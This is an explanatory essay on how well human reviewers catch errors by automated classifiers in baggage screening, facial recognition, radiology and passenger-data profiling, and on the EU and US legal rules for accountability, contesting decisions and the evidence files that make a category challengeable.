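### Alarms at checkpoints and cameras

Security staff can often get an independent check within minutes, but first they have to decide whether an alarm deserves one.

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) gave 30 certified screeners and 31 students X-ray images, half of which showed a gun or a knife. Half of each group could use an aid that was right 75% of the time. It never missed a weapon, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or pointed to the wrong object. The aid improved the students' detection but not the screeners'.

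The screeners nevertheless agreed with the aid more often than the students did, which Chavaillaz and colleagues interpret as greater compliance and reliance. At least part of this has a simpler explanation, because every "no target" message was correct and a skilled screener who ignored the aid would also have agreed with it. An agreement rate cannot show whether people are following a tool or reaching the same answer on their own.

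False alarms can also lead staff to ignore correct ones. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on a simulated task with an explosives detector. When the detector raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, the screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms for explosives that were hard to see. If such a detector caught 90% of those explosives, and the screeners found none of the ones it missed, the checkpoint would stop about 45%.

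Real explosives are so rare that the share of correct alarms at an airport would be far below 30%. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions for responding to alarms when fewer than half are correct. For example, an airport could require a search of every flagged bag. Screeners could then no longer dismiss a correct alarm, but staff would also have to search every bag that caused a false one.

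With facial recognition, the person checked is a member of the public. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, studied the last six of ten police deployments of live facial recognition. Officers compared each alert with the watchlist photograph and decided whether to stop the person. Davies (2019) reports that only 8 of the software's 42 matches could be considered correct with "absolute confidence". Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that the officers judged matches correct at three times the true rate.

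Eight out of 42 is 19%, so the officers must have accepted about 57% of the matches, or 24. At most a third of those were right. The officers' review helped by removing about 18 alerts that were probably wrong, but it left about 16 people whom the officers wrongly believed to be on the list. The sample is small, and a few of the dismissed matches may have been correct, because an officer who dismisses a match has no reason to check the person's identity. The Metropolitan Police, which had commissioned the report, attacked its findings (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*).

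Police cameras in London now scan far more people, over 3 million in a year according to Big Brother Watch (2025). At the limit of 1 false alert per 1,000 people, officers would have to judge about 3,000 false alerts a year.

### Does a review requirement make a faulty system look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 laws, policies and other official documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human involvement. (The next section covers the legal duties themselves.)

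Green argues that people cannot do what these policies require, because the evidence suggests they are poor at telling good outputs from bad ones. Green also argues that the policies let officials justify a faulty system by pointing to the reviewer as a safeguard, and that they shift blame from the people who chose the system to the employee who approved its output.

The main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has a purpose only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be accurate in the first place.

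After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the software companies blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to use software with that error rate.

But Green's evidence is uneven. Much of it concerns people who predict future behaviour and cannot check a prediction when they make it. For example, US judges often detain defendants whom a program recommends for release. Green counts this as harmful discretion, but because of the selective labels problem, a higher detention rate does not by itself show that the judges predicted badly. The finding that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score is much stronger evidence of a problem.

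Green also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a program's errors, possibly because they had details of each report as well as the score. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, at the same specificity. The radiologists using AI could call a woman back for further tests, but the trial did not measure how many of the program's errors they corrected.

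These cases support a narrower conclusion than Green's: review can work when reviewers have their own evidence, time to use it and the power to act on it. They do not weaken the point about legitimacy. If an agency gives an officer a "high risk" score and no other information about the traveller, the officer's review is nominal and protects very little against error.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human review works, and obtain public approval. An agency that believes its officers can catch the algorithm's errors would have to test whether they can.

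### Designing a review that can find errors

The evidence points to several ways of making a review more useful, all of which cost something.

| Design choice | What it improves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record a judgement before seeing the output | Prevents the output from shaping the first opinion, and shows later changes | A full reading of each case, so it saves little time |
| Reviewers can obtain outside evidence | Reveals errors that the data cannot show | Searches, scans, delay and sometimes physical risk |
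| Reviewers also see some cleared cases | Gives them a chance to find misses | Most of the extra cases contain nothing |
| Managers plant some wrong outputs | Measures how many errors reviewers catch | Deception, and harm if nobody withdraws a planted error |
| Reviewers have time and authority to overrule | Makes disagreement practical | More staff, and some wrong overrides |
| Managers compare overrides with outcomes | Shows whether disagreement helps | Follow-up of accepted and rejected outputs |

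Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of algorithms. A preliminary decision is not enough on its own, since all the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed formed an opinion first, and those in two departments then ignored the tool. Recording the decision still helps a validator, because the record shows which answers changed after the reviewer saw the output.

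Explanations are a less certain remedy. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that medical AI should let doctors understand how it reached a recommendation so they can question it. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the program worked. Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong advice even though they had been told the system was unreliable. An organisation with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on access to older scans or a hand search.

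Adding cleared cases is inefficient if managers choose them purely at random. In the example of 10,000 bags, 585 randomly chosen cleared bags would double the reviewers' work and contain, on average, fewer than one of the 10 missed items. Choosing more of them from just below the cut-off should find more misses. Mixing cleared bags with flagged ones, without telling reviewers which is which, also stops reviewers from assuming that every bag is suspicious.

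*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the fictional threats airports insert into X-ray images also give screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare. To test how well people review a classifier, managers would instead plant wrong verdicts, such as "clear" on a bag known to hold a knife. If reviewers catch 30 of 40, their measured catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 87%. The planted errors should resemble the classifier's real ones, since obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. A hospital should use old cases with known outcomes so that a planted error can't affect a patient's treatment.

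Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the classifier without being punished. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. This may discourage careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easiest choice for a busy employee. Asking for reasons for a random sample of agreements too would reduce the pressure to agree.

How often reviewers override a classifier means little without data on outcomes. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half to accepting nearly all. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans almost doubled,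 and patient mortality did not change.

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the software, or that they had stopped checking it as their workload grew. Unchanged mortality is reassuring, but deaths depend on much more than how a radiologist reads one scan, so mortality could stay the same even with many missed clots or needless treatments.

Suppose that 25 of every 100 positive findings are false alarms and radiologists reject 12 of the 100. If all 12 are false alarms, the review nearly halves the errors, from 25 to 13. If only 4 are false alarms and the other 8 are real clots, 21 false alarms remain and 8 clots are missed, for a total of 29 errors, more than the 25 without review. The hospital needs independent checks on a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected findings to tell these situations apart.

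## Who answers for a category, and how a person can contest it

A reviewer who disagrees with a classifier can change one decision, but not the category behind it. The person it flagged can do even less. If officers search a traveller with a "high risk" score and find nothing, that alone doesn't show the score was wrong, so she has no fact to dispute.

The category does depend on facts, but several organisations hold them, because each made some of the choices that produced it.

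| Choice | Who usually makes it | What a challenger could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What a flag should detect | The agency or hospital that buys the system | A written target condition and the reason for looking for it |
| Which records stand in for the target | The developer | Evidence that, say, past seizures resemble the cases the buyer wants to find |
| What each label records | The officers, doctors or programs that assigned it | Their rule, the information they had and the results of rechecking a sample |
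| How the inputs become a score | The developer | Tests against independent checks |
| Where the cut-off lies | The organisation that operates the system | The expected misses and false alarms at that setting |
| What happens after a flag | The operator's staff | What their searches or further tests found |

All of these people can do their jobs properly and still produce a bad category. Officers may honestly record what they found in the containers they chose to open, a developer may reproduce those records accurately, and an agency may buy the result because it passed a held-out test. If a trader then complains that officers always hold up his goods, each can say the problem lies with someone else's choice.

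Somebody therefore has to answer for the whole category. When a public body uses the system, European courts have tended to hold that body responsible. This makes sense because it sets the system's purpose and can refuse to buy from a developer who withholds information. Under product law, responsibility falls first on the manufacturer.

### The EU's passenger-data judgment

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) with the itinerary, contact details and payment information. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the records for flights into and out of the EU to a special unit in each member state. Member states can extend this to flights within the EU. The unit's software compares every record with databases and with criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. A hypothetical criterion is a one-way ticket on a certain route,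 bought in cash the day before.

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the directive in case C-817/19, but read it as setting strict limits.

Staff must fix the criteria in advance and review them regularly, partly to reduce false positives. The criteria must target people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect, for example because of how they prepare for and make their journeys. They must also take account of both exonerating and incriminating circumstances. A funeral would be an exonerating circumstance for the travellers in an earlier example who book late, pay in cash and stay two days.

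The criteria also may not discriminate by race, religion, health or similar traits, even indirectly, so a neutral-sounding rule is unlawful if it puts a group defined by one of these traits at a particular disadvantage. This is hard to test because the directive forbids units to process data that reveal those traits, so a unit can't count how many people of each religion its criteria pick out.

A person must review each match individually and drop it if nothing supports a reasonable suspicion. The unit must give reviewers clear, objective criteria and keep records of both the automated step and the review. Authorities can't base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated match alone.

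The court relied on these reviews because the software was so often wrong. Reviewers rejected the matches for at least five out of six people it identified in 2018 and 2019. The court called this number of false positives "fairly substantial" but did not find the scheme unsuitable, since it had also identified some passengers who presented a risk. It held that the scheme's suitability "essentially depends" on the reviews working properly.

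The figure is a limited measure of the criteria because it combines their matches with matches from the databases, where a traveller may share a name with a wanted person. It also counts a match as false when a reviewer rejected it, which is not an independent check. Reviewers thought the authorities should examine the remaining one in six people further, and some of them were presumably innocent. Nobody knows how many dangerous travellers the software missed. The court relied on reviewers without any measurement of their accuracy, and reviewers who see only the booking data can correct a mistaken identity more easily than they can detect a worthless pattern.

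The judgment is more demanding about what people may see when they contest a decision.

| Who | Access to the criteria and the program |
|---|---|
| The traveller, when dealing with the authority | Enough to understand how they work and decide whether to go to court, but not necessarily the criteria themselves |
| The traveller, in court | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, unless state security is at stake |
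| The judge | All the grounds and evidence, with no exception for state security |
| The unit's data protection officer | All the data the unit processes, and the criteria and databases |
| The national supervisory authority | Power to investigate and audit the criteria and databases |

This gives a traveller a way to attack the category itself. But she first has to know that a match led to her search.

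### Does the judgment exclude all machine learning?

According to the court, the requirement that criteria be "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weights attached to them, "without human intervention or review". Lawyers disagree about how much this excludes.

On a narrow reading, the judgment excludes only software that alters itself, so a developer could still train a model on past cases, have staff approve the result and then freeze it. On a wide reading, it would allow little or no machine learning, because the court also objected that nobody may be able to explain why an AI program produced a match. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls the judgment a de facto ban on machine learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the passage as an attempt to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in developing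 criteria. Such a limit could also affect a program that only proposes criteria for staff to adopt.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. If the court had meant to exclude every trained model, it wouldn't have needed to specify models that change without human review. But freezing a large neural network doesn't make it easier to explain, so a unit that used one would struggle to justify a match to a judge. A small model with ten booking details and visible weights could probably meet both requirements. Such a model would still be circular if its training labels came only from travellers whom earlier criteria had picked out.

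States have been slow to change their practice. The judgment sets requirements but doesn't prescribe how states must meet them in law or practice, according to a discussion paper from the Council of the EU (2022), which represents national governments. Much of the debate since then has concerned which flights states may cover. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (CJEU, 2022), explains that a state may not monitor all flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the national law in October 2023. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, was still urging states to adapt their laws to the judgment. These responses have done little to clarify which trained models a unit may use.

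### Bridges and the duty to test

South Wales Police began trials of live facial recognition in 2017. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged them in court after cameras twice scanned crowds he was in, once at a protest. The High Court dismissed his case in 2019. It saw no firm evidence that the software discriminated, and it treated officer review as a safeguard because nobody would be stopped unless an officer had checked the match and agreed with it.

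Bridges won in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Tomlinson (2020) sets out the three grounds in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*. The law left officers too much discretion, including over whom to put on a watchlist. The force had not adequately assessed the risks to privacy. It had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions might contribute to discrimination.

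The equality ruling matters most for validation. The judges found that the police force had never tried to satisfy itself, through its own tests or someone independent, that the software was not biased. They did not find that the software was biased. Officer review could not make up for the missing checks, because the equality duty concerns what an authority finds out before and while it uses a system, and because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the group that represented Bridges, concludes in the talk *Bridges v South Wales Police* that an authority can't rely on a lack of evidence to show that it has met the duty.

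The force lacked evidence. The manufacturer treated its training data as confidential, and the police had figures only for people who had triggered an alert, because the system deleted everyone else's data almost at once to protect their privacy. Equal numbers of false alerts can hide unequal rates. If five women and five men set off false alerts, but 1,000 women and 4,000 men had walked past, the women's rate would be four times the men's. The police could have measured such rates with volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory later did.

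Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm for discrimination. Since Bridges, a public body in England and Wales has had to make reasonable enquiries into whether its software is biased, even if nobody has proved that it is. This is sensible, since no individual could recruit hundreds of volunteers or obtain the software. But although authorities must investigate and take account of what they find, the duty doesn't dictate what they then decide. The police chiefs who restored the lower cut-off for custody-photo searches already knew about the bias, so a duty to test would not have stopped them.

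### Manufacturer, hospital and clinician

Medical law divides responsibility more explicitly, although mostly for the device and its use rather than for the category.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Obtains FDA clearance or approval if the device needs it; reports deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days | Shows safety and performance through a clinical evaluation; monitors the device on the market; reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
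| Hospital | Reports deaths linked to a device to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days | Reports and pays damages as national law requires; will have extra duties under the AI Act |
| Clinician | Has no federal duty to report; must meet the professional standard of care | Must meet the national standard of care; may also have a national duty to report |

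The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), its main law on medical devices, requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. This is a useful rule for a patient, because the purpose of a cancer detector is to find cancer, not to agree with radiologists. But it does not fix a reference standard for every device, so a manufacturer may argue that agreement is the best available evidence. (The FDA's guidance on benchmarks is firmer about what to call it.)

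Incident reports are a weak check on categories, because hospitals seldom hear of missed cases, and when a tumour is found a year later, staff may not connect it to the software.

In the US, a patient's right to sue the manufacturer depends partly on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval blocks many claims under state law about a device's design or labelling. The FDA instead clears most AI devices as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) leaves much more room for claims about cleared devices. A new tool could be equivalent to an older one and share its faulty benchmark, so clearance alone doesn't show that the category is right.

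A clinician answers for the decision to act on a result. A doctor who ignores a patient's obvious symptoms because the software found nothing may be negligent. But a doctor can't reasonably be expected to discover that the developer's labels omitted a fifth of the cases. The hospital can more easily ask for the label record before buying the software.

### When a classifier is a defective product

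The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and the effects of any ability to keep learning. If the product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it.

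In an earlier example, labels written by a language model identified 76% of collapsed lungs. If a tool finds 95% of those labelled cases and none of the others, its true sensitivity is about 72%. Suppose the manufacturer advertises 95%, and a patient dies of a collapsed lung that the tool missed. The miss alone proves little, because a tool with 95% sensitivity also misses 1 case in 20. The family needs to show that the tool's true sensitivity is about 72%, but the manufacturer has the label record.

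If the family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect if any of these is true:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

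A further presumption applies if technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove its case. The family then need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It could, for example, try to show that the patient would have died even with a prompt diagnosis.

A manufacturer may also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. The defence should be hard to use here, because comparing a sample of labels with CT scans is a well-known check. The manufacturer might have a better defence if it stated plainly in the instructions that the 95% measured agreement with labels taken from reports. Courts will have to decide how much such a warning changes what a patient is entitled to expect.

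The directive helps other people less. A hospital that only uses a tool is not its manufacturer, but it may become one if it substantially modifies the tool, which could include retraining it. A wrongly searched traveller usually can't claim, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not humiliation or a missed flight. American claimants can already obtain documents from the other side in a lawsuit, but they have no equivalent general set of presumptions.

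### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category distinct from a high-risk score. The category includes many systems for biometric identification, policing, migration and border control, along with AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to manage the origin and labelling of their data, and their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This comes close to requiring a label record. A developer who uses cost to represent need would have to state that assumption, and a regulator could ask for evidence for it.

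The rule on accuracy is less helpful. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes developers declare the level and the measure in the instructions, but it doesn't specify what to compare the system with. A developer could declare 97% accuracy on a held-out test whose labels came from the same source as the training data. The best argument against accepting that figure relies on both articles, since accuracy can hardly be appropriate if the labels don't measure what the system is for. Article 15 also tells developers to reduce feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale, but it doesn't clearly cover a customs model that is frozen for a year and then retrained on its own flags.

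The European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and are warned about automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border agencies. Even where it applies, a second person comparing the same two photographs would add little independent evidence.

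None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile |
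| July 27, 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to check for bias |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including policing and border control |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices and some other products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other older systems need to comply only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hospital or border agency could therefore keep using some systems for years without meeting these requirements. The requirements largely don't apply to airport baggage scanners, because aviation-security law covers that equipment and EU officials have to adapt that law separately.

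The permission to check for bias lets developers and users of a system process data on traits such as ethnicity if other data won't do, provided they keep the data under strict security and later delete it. This would have been useful to the police in Bridges, but it doesn't require users to make such checks. The permission also refers to the EU's general data-protection laws but not to the passenger-data directive, so it is doubtful whether a passenger unit could use it.

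Lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices into the group of products that sector laws mainly govern, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Devices will instead have to meet both device law and the AI Act. However, the European Commission must decide by August 2, 2027 where existing product rules give equal protection, and can then limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on data. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) for simpler device rules would also change how the AI Act applies to devices.

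Enforcement may also be uneven. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several EU member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise these systems.

### What an explanation can reveal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that significantly affect a person. Organisations can try to avoid the restriction by having an employee make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The person can therefore hold the scoring company responsible, even though the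 bank made the final decision.

The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose staff nearly always follow a score, although the court did not decide that. The reasoning matters for accountability because it depends on how much the score influences the decision in practice, not on who signed it.

In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's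 right to an explanation.

An explanation of this kind can expose a wrong input. Suppose a traveller is told that he would have scored 30 instead of 70 had he bought a return ticket. If he did buy one, he has found an error. If his ticket was one-way, the explanation is accurate, but it does not show whether people with one-way tickets carry contraband more often. To dispute that, he needs to know how often officers found contraband when they searched people with one-way tickets and people with return tickets.

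The GDPR also doesn't cover police work against crime, which has separate and weaker rules on access. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation (European Commission, *Article 86*). A person can ask the organisation that used a listed high-risk system what role the system played in a harmful decision and what the main elements of the decision were. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the answer must let people challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 doesn't expressly require evidence that the category is valid, and EU or national law can make exceptions to the right.

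It also covers only the uses on one list, which includes emergency triage of patients but not medical devices in general. A patient whose scan a program misread may therefore have no right under the article. The 2026 amendments did not postpone the article, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk start in December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

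White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reported in August that Parliament and member states were still negotiating changes to the GDPR as well.

### Redress for travellers in the United States

Travellers whom US officials repeatedly delay or stop from boarding can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). It works best for mistaken identity. If a traveller shares a name with someone on a watchlist, the department can issue a number to enter when booking, which helps airlines and officials tell the two apart.

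Arguing that a listing was wrong in the first place is much harder. Until 2015 the government would not confirm whether a person was on the No Fly List. A federal court in Oregon held in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) that the process for challenging a listing was unconstitutional, and the government revised it. US citizens and permanent residents who have been denied boarding can now learn whether they are on the list. They may also receive an unclassified summary of the reasons, although the government can withhold some or all of them for security.

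In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't relist him for the same conduct. If removal alone ended a lawsuit, an agency could stop each challenge by taking one name off the list and leave its criteria unchanged.

The revised process covers the No Fly List, where officials can confirm that a traveller is listed and the traveller can dispute the reason. When a risk rule selects a traveller for extra screening, there may be no listing to confirm or reason to dispute. The traveller can still complain to DHS TRIP, but a reply saying that officials have corrected any errors in their records would not reveal the rule or how often it is right.

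### What the file must contain

A person can contest a category only if somebody kept the evidence. The organisation that operates the classifier should hold one file for the category and a shorter one for each decision, even if the developer supplies parts of them.

| Entry | What it allows someone to dispute |
|---|---|
| The target condition, its time limit and the purpose of a flag | Whether the agency is looking for something definite and lawful |
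| The label record, with the results of independent checks | Whether the training cases represent the target condition |
| Results of random checks at every score level, including cleared cases | Whether a high score means a higher risk, and how much higher |
| The same results for relevant groups | Whether the score works for people like the complainant |
| The cut-off, who chose it and the errors they expected | Whether the number of false alarms is justified |
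| The inputs, score, software version and cut-off for this decision | Whether the data were right and the program worked |
| What the reviewer saw, decided and wrote, with times | Whether the review added any evidence |
| Every change to the labels, criteria or cut-off, with its author | Who answers for the version in use that day |

The file should name a person who can change the category, not just reverse a single decision. If publishing the criteria would help smugglers avoid them, the agency can withhold those entries from the public but must show them to a judge or an independent auditor, much as the passenger-data judgment requires. It can usually publish the target condition and the overall results of random checks without revealing how the score works.

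Suppose the traveller from the beginning of the section learns that "high risk" means a 5% chance of carrying undeclared goods, and that officers searched her because she had booked late and paid in cash. Over two years, the agency has searched 400 randomly chosen travellers with high scores and the same booking pattern, and found undeclared goods on 2 of them. If the 5% were right for this group, the agency should have found goods on about 20, and finding 2 or fewer would be almost impossible by chance. She can argue that the category is wrong for people like her, and the agency has to answer with evidence about those travellers or stop treating the pattern as a sign of high risk.
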